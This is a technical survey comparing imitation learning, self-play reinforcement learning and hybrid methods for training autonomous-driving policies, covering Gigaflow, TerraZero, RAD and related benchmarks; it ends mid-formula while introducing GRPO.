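DAgger is awkward to use with human drivers because someone has to let a half-trained policy get into trouble and then label hundreds of moments without holding the wheel. Driving researchers therefore often replace the human with a program or policy that has privileged state and can provide labels immediately. Rowe and colleagues do this with their reward-trained policy as the teacher, so their camera policy imitates that policy rather than people. According to a lecture summary in KE:SAI's *Talks*, such teachers react to hazards that the student's sensors cannot detect, and correcting this mismatch sharply reduced infractions.

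Bansal and colleagues found an easier approximation. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end. This trains the network on examples of an off-course car and a path back to the lane. These examples carry a tenth of the normal weight so that the network doesn't also learn to leave the lane.

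Closed-loop fine-tuning, as in *RoaD*, comes closer to covering the policy's real mistakes. The cloned policy drives in a simulator, biased towards the recorded path, and those drives become new demonstrations. No human has to label anything, but training then needs a simulator, and the examples stay close to the recording.

### The copycat problem

Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 10, recorded at ten steps per second. A policy that always repeats the last action would predict 299 of the 300 steps correctly, but when it controls a car stopped at a light, it never starts moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is a particularly troublesome form of compounding error because the policy's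 error rate on recordings is so low.

Any policy that can work out its previous action, for instance from two successive images or the car's speed, can take this shortcut. That explains why, in several earlier studies, policies that saw more of the past predicted unseen recordings better but drove worse. Testing on more recordings would not have exposed the fault.

Wen and colleagues looked for this repetition in six simulated robots. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every case. On a two-legged walker, the squared error was 0.0046 for the clone and 0.0247 for the expert. Clones that repeated themselves more tended to earn less reward, and some never moved from their starting position. These robots were not cars, but Bansal and colleagues describe the same danger at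 stop signs, where a network may learn to stop only if it has already begun to slow down.

To fix this, they hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on the sign. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features, and trained the first to remove any information that revealed the previous action but didn't help predict the next one.

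KE:SAI's training stages serve the same purpose. The image network learns to process images before the planner receives the speed. The route points come last, because a policy that has them from the start steers towards them even when one is off the road. Training hides each of the three points 91 percent of the time, so about 75 percent of examples have none. With the same amount of computation, adding the points last worked better than supplying them from the start.

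### One recorded future

As KE:SAI points out, a recorded drive shows only one way through a scene, though others may be just as safe. If the human waited behind a van, cloning lowers the probability of passing it, even if the gap was ample. Across thousands of similar scenes, some drivers wait and others pass, so a planner can learn both options if it doesn't average them.

KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a path and can produce a different path each time. At a fork, for example, it can produce a path that takes either the left or the right branch.

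Kirby and colleagues have their planner, DrivoR, propose a set of paths $\tau_i$ and train only the one closest to the human's path $\hat\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_i \lVert \tau_i - \hat\tau \rVert_1$$

The other proposals receive no correction from that example, so one can specialise in waiting and another in going. The planner then has to choose between them, and the recording doesn't show which of two unrecorded paths is better. DrivoR chooses using its predicted PDMS sub-scores, so this solution relies on the verifiable outcomes that pure imitation was meant to do without.

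Rowe and colleagues, who regard the faults of cloning as intrinsic and say that more data won't remove them, provide a test of how much this matters. On HUGSIM, another photorealistic closed-loop simulator, a version of DrivoR that outputs a single path scored 20.7 out of 100 when it learned from human paths and 33.2 when it learned from their reward-trained teacher. The gap was much smaller for the version with several proposals, which scored 35.7 with human paths, 38.1 with human paths and synthetic scenes, and 38.5 with the teacher. On the hardest group of scenes, learning from human paths alone did better, by 32.5 to 21.6. A good part of the weakness that seemed to come from human data therefore came from the planner.

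### Crashes that nobody recorded

*Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) notes that human drivers cover hundreds of thousands of miles between traffic incidents. At that rate, Waymo's 5.6 million miles would contain a few dozen incidents at most. ChauffeurNet's training data contained no collisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore let some of their altered paths run into other vehicles or off the road, and added a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted outline and another road user. This penalty is very close to a reward for a verifiable outcome, but the network does not need trial and error to learn from it. The amount of overlap changes smoothly with the predicted position, so training can calculate directly which way to move the path.

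*RAP* (2025) creates synthetic scenes by rebuilding annotated scenes from simple 3D shapes, which makes it practical to produce many variations. Planners trained with these scenes took first place on four benchmarks. DrivoR's PDMS on NAVSIM was 93.1 with the standard training recordings and 94.6 with 134,000 synthetic scenes added.

Synthetic scenes have no human driver, so someone or something has to supply the right response to an invented emergency. If a planner or a scoring rule supplies it, the model is no longer learning that response from human recordings. Andreas Geiger of KE:SAI, the group behind the one-day recipe, argues in another of its *Talks* that imitation of skewed real-world data cannot cover rare situations. He favours reinforcement learning after imitation.

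### Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

*DriveZero* states the remaining objection, that the quality and coverage of the recorded driving constrain what an imitator learns. These are separate limits, and quality is a much less strict one than it sounds.

Suppose 100 drivers pass the double-parked van, and five of them, not paying attention, pull out into too small a gap. A clone that chooses each action as often as people do will make the same mistake 5 percent of the time, but one that always takes the most common action will never make it, and so will drive better than the average driver it learned from. Waymo's choice among 128 plans has a similar effect, because a careless plan is far from the others and is seldom chosen. Both methods remove only mistakes that few drivers make, so if most people follow the car ahead too closely, the clone will too.

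Choosing which drivers to imitate can help with bad habits that many drivers share. Baniodeh and colleagues used only the driving of Waymo's safety drivers, to keep the quality of the data high. If the chosen drivers all keep a proper distance, a model that imitates them will too. However, this selection leaves less data, and probably less variety in it.

Neither averaging drivers nor selecting among them adds a manoeuvre that isn't in the recordings. If no driver ever braked and swerved round a child at 50 km/h, the policy has no example of it to copy. A network might still combine braking and swerving from other scenes, but the evidence for this kind of generalisation is poor. Geiger reports that on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in CARLA with unfamiliar objects and situations, leading imitation-trained policies did far worse on the unfamiliar versions. They had memorised how to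 avoid known obstacles and ignored new ones.

On NAVSIM, the imitator DrivoR nearly matches the human drivers it learned from, scoring 94.6 against 94.8 for their own paths. DrivoR makes more progress (91.6 against 87.5) but is worse at avoiding near misses (96.9 against 100). The humans' perfect safety scores are partly due to NAVSIM's use of replayed traffic. DrivoR's lead in progress doesn't come from imitation alone, because its scoring network gives higher scores to paths that get further, and Kirby and colleagues describe an extra training target that speeds up the human's path.

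## The case for learning from outcomes alone

Human drivers rarely crash, so a policy that imitates them learns little about crashes. A policy that learns by trial and error crashes often at first, and soon has thousands of examples of gaps that were too small and swerves that came too late. It also practises recovering from its own errors, without anyone having to alter recorded trajectories to simulate them, and it can keep manoeuvres that work even if no recorded driver used them.

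This learning has to happen in a simulator, because a half-trained policy would crash real cars. The argument therefore depends on simulated driving that takes little computation and traffic worth practising in. Self-play helps with both. Every car in the scene is learning, so one simulation of a street with 50 cars yields 50 drivers' experience. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) describe the effect on traffic as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding drivers improve along with the policy and nobody has to design harder scenes. Rowe and colleagues add that the range of situations grows with the computation used, whereas a set of recordings grows only when somebody drives more.

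### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took self-play for driving much further than anyone had before. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world uses one of eight CARLA maps, which the simulator stretches, skews or mirrors to make 128 variants. It puts between 1 and 150 road users at random places on the road and gives each a random destination, with up to three waypoints. The simulator uses no scripted scenes or recorded traffic. Jams, merges and standoffs at junctions arise because many agents need to get through the same place.

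One neural network with about three million parameters drives all the agents, and the critic has another three million. At each step the network receives the agent's own speed and position in its lane, the shape of the nearby road, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations or acceleration. It picks one of 12 actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. Agents range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, so the same weights control pedestrians and lorries. In one test scene, a slim vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn and a large one made a three-point turn.

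The reward is a sum of nine terms. For most of them, the simulator draws a new weight for each agent at the start of each episode.

| Term | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination |
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | up to 0.1 per step for each limit exceeded |
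| Lane | small penalties for facing the wrong way or straying from the centre |
| Speed | +0.0025 per second for moving along the lane |
| Reversing | up to 0.0075 per second |
| Time | 0.000025 per second, except when stationary |

In reward conditioning, the agent receives the weights of its reward function as part of its input. The network thus learns a range of driving styles, and a designer can later choose a cautious one by setting those weights, without retraining.

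The collision weight changes how much risk an agent will take to get past the double-parked van. Suppose again that the car reaches its goal in ten seconds if it goes now and in thirteen if it waits, and that a bad gap leads to a collision after two seconds, at 5 metres per second, which ends the drive. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds. If only the goal and the collision count, an agent with the lowest collision weight does better by going whenever the chance of a collision is below about 0.7 percent. With the highest weight, the threshold is about 0.2 percent. An oncoming agent can't see which of the two is waiting behind the van, so it has to drive in a way that works with either.

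Some agents drive worse than any choice of weights would make them. Up to 5 percent occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake hard for no reason. The policy trains alongside these agents but not on their experience, so it learns to handle their behavior without imitating it.

### Throwing away the easy driving

Before the compute-intensive part of training, Gigaflow's advantage filtering removes the steps from which PPO would learn almost nothing. It keeps a running average of the largest advantage in each batch and discards every step whose advantage has an absolute value below 1 percent of that average. If the average is 2, for example, the threshold is 0.02, so the filter discards a step with an advantage of 0.015 and keeps one with −0.3.

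The filter discarded about 80 percent of the experience on average, and more than 90 percent early in training, which raised throughput from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected the speedup but were surprised that the filter also produced a better driver. In trial runs with about 30 percent of the full computing budget, a policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time.

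### What 1.6 billion kilometres cost

A full Gigaflow training run covers a trillion steps, equal to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. At the quoted cost of "under $5 per million km", the run costs less than $8,000. It covers nearly 180 times the distance in Waymo's scaling study, whose 447,000 hours of recordings span about 9 million km.

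The price covers the final training run but not the development work before it. Once the policy seldom crashed, rare simulator bugs caused most of the remaining incidents, and the team repeatedly trained policies and watched videos of the crashes to find them. The simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road because the map had gaps less than a millimetre wide. The price is also low because the simulator doesn't render camera images.

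The policy learned to merge reliably only after very long training. In one test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway and every car has to merge. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After ten billion, cars in the far-left lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, or about 90 million km, every car got through reliably. Researchers running an earlier, smaller experiment might easily have concluded that self-play can't teach merging.

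### Results on other people's benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy zero-shot, meaning it had not trained on any benchmark's scenes or recordings. The table compares it with the strongest earlier planner they list for each test, using their own reruns for CARLA. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Strongest earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 (hand-written program) |
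| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 (hand-written program) |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 (planner using a diffusion model) |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 (cloned policy) |

Some of these results are stronger than others. On the LAV routes, Gigaflow's lead over the hand-written program could be chance, because that program's score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs and its designers had reported a score of 94. The lead on Longest6 is much larger than the variation between runs. Gigaflow probably had some advantage on both benchmarks because it trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. It had not trained on the nuPlan or Waymax roads, so those results are better evidence of generalisation, though its lead on nuPlan is under two points. Waymax has no combined score, so the team built one from progress, collisions and departures from the road. The separate figures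 are more informative. Gigaflow collided in 0.43 percent of scenes and left the road in 0.43 percent, while the cloned policy collided in 4.59 percent and left the road in 1.11 percent.

The benchmarks use different definitions of good driving, so a policy tuned to one of them might do badly on another. Gigaflow's policy led on all three with a reward that matches none of them exactly.

The team then examined the remaining collisions. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to get out of the way, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. IDM cars caused about 104 of them, for instance by swerving into the tested car, and 78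 scenes began with road users overlapping. The team judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

The results in CARLA are less favorable. Gridlock among the simulator's own cars accounted for 33 percent of the infractions, pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road for 20 percent, and imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights for 16 percent. Nearly a third had no such explanation. The team judged its own policy throughout, but it published videos of every reported infraction, so others can check its judgments.

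### Seventeen and a half years between incidents

In Gigaflow's best-known result, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, before a collision or a departure from the road. The team measured this in its own simulator, adding up many separate ten-minute drives at an average speed of about 20 km/h.

The conditions were much easier than in training. Every world had 50 roughly car-sized vehicles and no pedestrians or cyclists. All the vehicles ran the same policy with the highest collision penalty, so there were no aggressive drivers. The simulator no longer added noise to the vehicles' movements, the traffic lights kept to CARLA's normal timing, and the policy chose an action 15 times a second instead of about three. In each vehicle's observations, the other vehicles were enlarged by 10 cm on every side as a safety margin.

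This result is impressive as a test of whether a learned policy can drive for a very long time without doing something absurd. Small errors could have compounded over 3 million km, and cloned policies have trouble driving for a few minutes. But every car in the traffic was a careful copy of the same driver, so the result doesn't show how often the car would crash among other kinds of driver.

### Real scenes and real maps

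Gigaflow's maps are artificial, and its reward has nine terms. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) instead used 10,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and a reward with three terms. Up to 64 copies of a policy started at the recorded positions, and each had to reach the place the human driver had reached nine seconds later. The reward was +1 for getting within 2 metres of that place, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. The network had only about 50,000 parameters and trained for 24 hours on one graphics processor.

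On 10,000 scenes not used in training, the policy reached 99.8 percent of its goals. On average, 0.44 percent of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31 percent left the road. The figures were almost the same on the training scenes, so the policy had not simply memorised those scenes.

Cornelisse and colleagues compare these figures with those of the two leading imitation models in Waymo's 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic, which collided in 5 to 6 percent of scenes and left the road in 6 to 12 percent. The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The self-play figures count agents, whereas the imitation figures count scenes, and one crash among dozens of agents is enough for a scene to count. The self-play agents were also given destinations, and each disappeared on arrival, which cleared the road for the rest. The imitation models' task was instead to match the full range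 of human behaviour.

This policy never learned from a human action, but its starting points and goals came from human drivers, so each goal was known to be reachable in nine seconds. TerraZero, which Applied Intuition presented in July 2026, relies less on human driving. Wu and colleagues take only road layouts from the Waymo dataset, nuPlan's four cities and five CARLA towns, and generate everything else.

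The TerraZero paper makes three criticisms of Gigaflow. First, Gigaflow trains on distorted versions of a few artificial maps. Second, its worlds contain only copies of the policy and motionless boxes, so it never meets anything modelled as a construction site or a jaywalker. Third, it uses a single model of motion for every type of road user, so a lorry differs from a car only in size. TerraZero adds parked cars, clusters of crashed vehicles, roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and cars that follow hand-written rules. Its pedestrians can turn on the spot, and its model of lorry motion includes the forces on the tyres.

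A single TerraZero policy ranked first on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. InterPlan includes situations such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, which TerraZero deliberately generates in training. The result therefore shows that practice with rare situations helps, which is much of the argument for simulation, but it doesn't show that the policy would cope with a kind of hazard its designers had left out. The policy also learned to drive on the left without being told to, because the map gives the direction of each lane and the reward penalises going against it.

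TerraZero simulates 1.3 million agent steps per second on one processor and 2.8 million on eight. That is a little over twice the 1.2 million that Gigaflow reached on eight with advantage filtering. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000, its speed without the filter, which would make TerraZero about five times as fast.

### Self-play from images

A policy that reads exact positions from a simulator can't drive a car that has only cameras. Yin (2026), in *Pictura*, explains that self-play has nevertheless relied on such positions because it needs an enormous number of steps, and simulators that draw realistic images are far too slow to provide them. Yin responds that a driving scene consists of a handful of boxes and lines, which a graphics processor can draw very quickly if it also runs the policy.

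Gigapixel, which Rowe and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses the same idea. It draws the scene from the driver's point of view, with vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. One processor produces about 50,000 agent steps per second. At that speed, Gigaflow's trillion steps would take about 230 days, and a large camera policy would slow the simulation further.

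The large camera policy learns from a small teacher rather than directly from rewards. The teacher, which sees exact positions, first learns by self-play with randomised reward weights, much as in Gigaflow. The camera policy then drives every car in Gigapixel. At each situation it reaches, the simulator copies the scene and lets the teacher drive all the cars in the copy for a short time. The resulting paths are the camera policy's training targets. This is DAgger with a program in place of the human, and every car in the scene supplies an example. The last stage retrains only the image-processing part of the network on real photographs paired with matching box drawings, so that each photograph leads to the same plan as its drawing.

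Driving improved with more self-play, and the reported results show no sign that the gains had stopped. On HUGSIM, the resulting planner slightly outscored the same planner trained on human paths, but even the best version completed only 50 percent of its routes on average. In the hardest group it completed 35 percent, compared with 47 percent for the planner trained on human paths. *DriveZero* also uses a reward-trained teacher to train a camera planner. The teacher generates paths to several different goals from the same recorded scene, which a recording can't provide.

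### Repeating Gigaflow

For some time, no open reproduction matched Apple's Gigaflow result. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes one attempt that fell short, so it was unclear how much of the result depended on details of the original code.

In *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (December 2026), Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues from the car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University released a simulator, training code and trained policies. The policies train only on CARLA maps and match the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero. The original recipe now runs on one processor instead of eight. With eight recent processors, OpenGigaflow reaches 10.5 million steps per second. If training keeps up that rate, the trillion steps that took Gigaflow nearly ten days would take a little over a day.

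OpenGigaflow matched TerraZero using only artificial maps, which suggests that high benchmark scores do not require real road layouts and weakens one of the complaints against Gigaflow. OpenGigaflow is not a fully independent replication, because Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both it and Gigaflow. TerraZero shares no authors with Gigaflow and also reached top scores with self-play, though with a different training recipe. Together, the two papers make it unlikely that Gigaflow's 2025 result was a fluke.

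### Is the reward really minimal?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use a reward with nine terms and a dozen adjustable settings. That is a lot for a reward they call "minimalistic" and for which they say they did not "design delicate reward terms". Several of the terms describe how people drive rather than what happens to the car. For example, staying in the middle of the lane is a convention, and a car that drives half a metre from the centre for a minute can lose about 0.2, a fifth of what it earns for reaching a goal.

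Other choices compensate for side effects of the reward. Because future rewards are discounted, waiting lowers an agent's expected return. An agent that expects to receive a reward of 1 just beyond a red light loses about 0.03 by waiting ten seconds and about 0.18 by waiting a minute. If the penalty for crossing the line is 0.1, the agent maximizes its reward by waiting at the short light and running the long one. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training, so that agents with a substantial penalty never learned that running a light could increase their reward. They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, to make the agents more likely to wait. These repairs are sensible, but they involved people judging how the cars ought to behave and adjusting the rules until the cars behaved that way.

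One reply is that the designers don't need to find exact weights, because the policy trains on a whole range of random ones. Someone still has to pick a driving style after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the settings until the policy drives like an ideal recorded driver, which would bring human data back in.

The three-term reward used on Waymo scenes is a better reply, because it shows that an agent can learn to avoid collisions, stay on the road and reach a goal with very little reward design. But the reward has no terms for red lights, lane direction or comfort, and the scenes last nine seconds. Gigaflow's extra terms are mostly there to make the driving lawful and tolerable over longer trips, and no experiment so far has achieved that with only three terms.

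### Practising with copies of oneself

A chess program that trains against itself can learn to beat anybody, because a sound move is sound against every opponent. Driving is partly cooperative, and two copies of a policy can cooperate in ways that a stranger wouldn't understand. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to people and unable to coordinate with them safely.

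Gigaflow's hidden goals, random weights and erratic drivers are meant to prevent this. A policy can't count on the other car to give way if some cars are reckless and a few are temporarily blind. But the agents differ only in ways the designers thought of, and even the erratic ones use the common policy between lapses. TerraZero therefore mixes in cars and pedestrians that follow hand-written rules, and it trains a population of policies so that the partners are not all identical. *SHRED* (2026) distinguishes the types of road user further, giving vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and ways of choosing goals as well as separate models of motion.

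The other reply is that the policy had never trained with IDM cars or CARLA's scripted traffic, yet it scored higher among them than planners built for those benchmarks. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the objection, that self-play drivers can share a road only with copies of themselves.

The nuPlan and Waymax tests are weaker evidence about how the policy would drive among people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe it as driving "amidst human drivers", but the other cars in these tests followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). They started from recorded human positions, but a formula decided when they braked, so they couldn't hesitate, wave the car through or get angry. More than half of the Waymax collisions were caused by IDM cars in ways the team considered unavoidable. A policy that had learned to expect reasonable drivers would crash in these same encounters,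 so calling the collisions unavoidable doesn't fully answer the objection that the policy relies on others to drive reasonably.

### Nearly perfect sight

Gigaflow's policy receives the positions of the 20 nearest road users, even those hidden behind a lorry. The simulator adds some noise to the car's own state, and the training system hides 40 to 50 percent of the map points at random, but neither step hides other road users. If a child behind a parked van is among the nearest 20, the policy receives her position before a human driver could see her. It can then brake in good time, and it never has a reason to slow down in case somebody is there.

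Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reply that nuPlan and Waymax derive their scenes from real sensor data, with missing objects, incorrect traffic light signals and obstacles that appear at the last moment, and that the policy handled these without special training. They attribute some of this to removing many of the traffic lights in training or giving them random timings, which taught the policy not to depend on them. These results cover moderate errors in a list of objects, but not the task of producing the list from camera images. The team says that sensing needs much closer modelling and that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy.

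Gigapixel deals with part of the problem because its camera policy can't see through obstacles, but its teacher still can. The teacher brakes when a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is about to step out, and drives past the same van at full speed when nobody is there. The two scenes look identical on camera, so the policy can only learn a compromise between the two responses. Training the camera policy directly on rewards would let it learn how cautious to be when its view is blocked, but Rowe and colleagues found that this took too much computation.

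## The case for imitation first and reinforcement learning second

Training a large camera policy on rewards takes much less computation if it can already drive. Many researchers therefore train the policy to imitate human drivers first, then use reinforcement learning to correct its dangerous failures. Recordings contain millions of examples of ordinary driving, such as following a lane or stopping at a light, so nobody has to write a reward for it. Recordings lack crashes, but a program can easily recognise and penalise them.

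Starting from a cloned policy also makes exploration easier, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the policy has tried. Suppose getting round the double-parked van takes six good choices in a row. A policy that makes each one with probability 0.1 succeeds about once in a million attempts. A clone that makes each one with probability 0.8 succeeds about a quarter of the time, so it soon has both successes and failures to learn from. Gigaflow could start from random driving because its simulator supplied a trillion steps, far more than a simulator with realistic camera images can.

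### Waymo's combined objective

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on both signals at once. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, and believed they were the first to combine the two methods with so much real driving data. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

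Training maximises the expected return plus the behavioural cloning objective, which is weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms shape the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere the policy depends mostly on the reward.

Because cloning teaches the car to keep its lane and a normal speed, the reward only has to cover safety:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

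Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The reward is zero if the car stays at least a metre from both. Passing 40 cm from the van lowers the reward by 0.6 per step, and touching it lowers the reward by 1. This graded penalty led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each crash or departure from the road.

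Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which segments were likely to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each policy, trained on the hardest tenth, collided or left the road. Progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human's. The closed-loop imitator learns from its own simulated drives but is still trained to match human driving.

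| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 98 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Cloning and reward | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 88 |

On the hardest 1 percent of segments, the combined policy failed 38 percent less often than the better imitator, but across all segments it failed slightly more often. So the reward helped where crashes were likely, which fits the argument for combining the methods, but it didn't make ordinary driving safer. The combined policy also covered 12 percent less distance than the human drivers, and some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. In a separate test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

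The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, which probably made the combined policy's results worse. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 80 failures by cause, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from the closed-loop imitator. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. This happened in six of the imitator's failures. But the combined policy, whose reward had no term for lanes, also had seven collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, while the imitator had none.

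### Fine-tuning after pretraining

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, split the training into two stages, as developers of language models do. Their network controls all the road users in simulated traffic. It first learned to predict recorded movements in 486,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Then it moved everyone itself for eight seconds at a time, and each road user received a reward at every step:

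$$r = -\lVert \text{position} - \text{recorded position} \rVert - \lambda \cdot \text{collision}$$

where "collision" is 1 if the road user overlaps another and 0 otherwise.

The human recordings get a realism score of 0.72 in Waymo's traffic simulation contest. On the same measure, a small network scored 0.49 after cloning alone, 0.32 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.60 after both. This supports the argument about exploration, because the network without pretraining did worst even though its reward measured its distance from the human at every step. The reinforcement learning algorithm was very simple, however, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

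The collision part of the score rose from 0.54 after cloning to 0.86 after fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from closed-loop training, in which the network learned to correct its own drift. The collision penalty added little, since the score was already 0.83 without it ($\lambda = 0$). With $\lambda = 10$ the score was also 0.83, and the average distance from the recorded positions had grown from 2.4 to 3.1 metres.

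### Crashing in reconstructed streets

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a policy that drives from camera images. The team reconstructed 4,305 recorded clips of dense, risky traffic with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. The view from a new position can be rendered quickly from these blobs, so if the policy steers left, its next images show the street from further left.

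The policy first learned to recognise lanes and road users, then cloned 2,000 hours of expert driving, and finally trained in 3,968 of the reconstructions. In this last stage, training alternated between PPO and further cloning, which served as a regulariser to keep the policy from moving too far from human driving. The reward consisted of four penalties: for hitting a moving road user, hitting a stationary object, straying too far from the human's path, and turning too far from the human's heading. Any of these events ended the drive.

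Gao and colleagues always started from the cloned policy, varied the mix of PPO and cloning, and tested the resulting policies in the other 337 reconstructions.

| PPO steps per cloning step | Collisions, % of scenes | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 22.9 | 77 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 30 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 42 |
| PPO only | 14.3 | 48 |

The best mix of cloning and PPO had well under half the collisions of cloning alone. It also did better than PPO alone, so imitating human drivers seems to have improved safety as well as style. The best ratio is less certain, because the results for four and eight PPO steps differ by only 12 scenes.

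When Gao and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting moving road users, the collision rate rose back to 23.8 percent. Penalising the outcome clearly mattered here, unlike in Waymo's traffic study. One likely reason for the difference is that RAD penalises distance from the human's path only beyond a threshold, so the policy gets less guidance from the recording.

RAD supplements the penalties with training objectives that push the policy toward the right correction. After a collision with something ahead, for instance, they shift probability from all the faster actions to all the slower ones. Without these objectives, the collision rate was 24.9 percent, no better than cloning. A penalty that arrives only at the moment of a crash can be too little for even a pretrained policy to learn from.

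### A new city without new recordings

Companies usually record human drivers in a city before their cars drive there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) introduce NOMAD, a method that replaces those recordings with self-play on the new city's map. They cloned a policy from human driving in Boston and tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its goal within nine seconds in only 42 percent of the scenes.

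They then generated 25,600 practice scenes from the Singapore map, using speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Copies of the policy drove all the cars. The reward had the same three terms and weights as in the earlier self-play work on Waymo scenes. The training objective also included a pull towards the Boston clone $\pi^0$:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi^0(a)\log\frac{\pi^0(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

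$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged here over the situations the policy encounters. Suppose the clone waits or goes with equal probability. If the new policy waits 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.51, and if it waits 99 percent of the time, it is 1.61. The penalty is therefore small when the new policy only prefers one action, but it keeps growing as the policy gets closer to ruling out something the clone would often do.

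After a billion steps, which took 72 hours of graphics processor time, the policy succeeded in 87 to 94 percent of the Singapore scenes, depending on the point in training. The share of episodes in which a car left the road fell from 36 percent to 0.9 percent. A clone trained on 3,200 human-driven scenes from Singapore succeeded in only 55 percent. That is little data for cloning, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play would beat a clone trained on a company's recordings. Every car in the test also ran the same policy.

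Wang and colleagues also trained a policy by self-play on the Singapore map without the clone. It reached its goal almost every time but drove less realistically. The Boston recordings therefore made the car drive more like a human, but it could learn to reach its goal without them.

### Vision-language-action models and GRPO

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and output a driving plan, often with written reasoning. They are built on models trained on large collections of images and text. Developers train them to reproduce recorded driving and increasingly add a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents one such model, from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It gives the usual reason for adding reinforcement learning, which is that a recording shows only one of several acceptable futures.

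These models have billions of parameters, and PPO would need a critic of similar size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the critic by having the model propose several plans for the same scene and comparing them with one another. If plan $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

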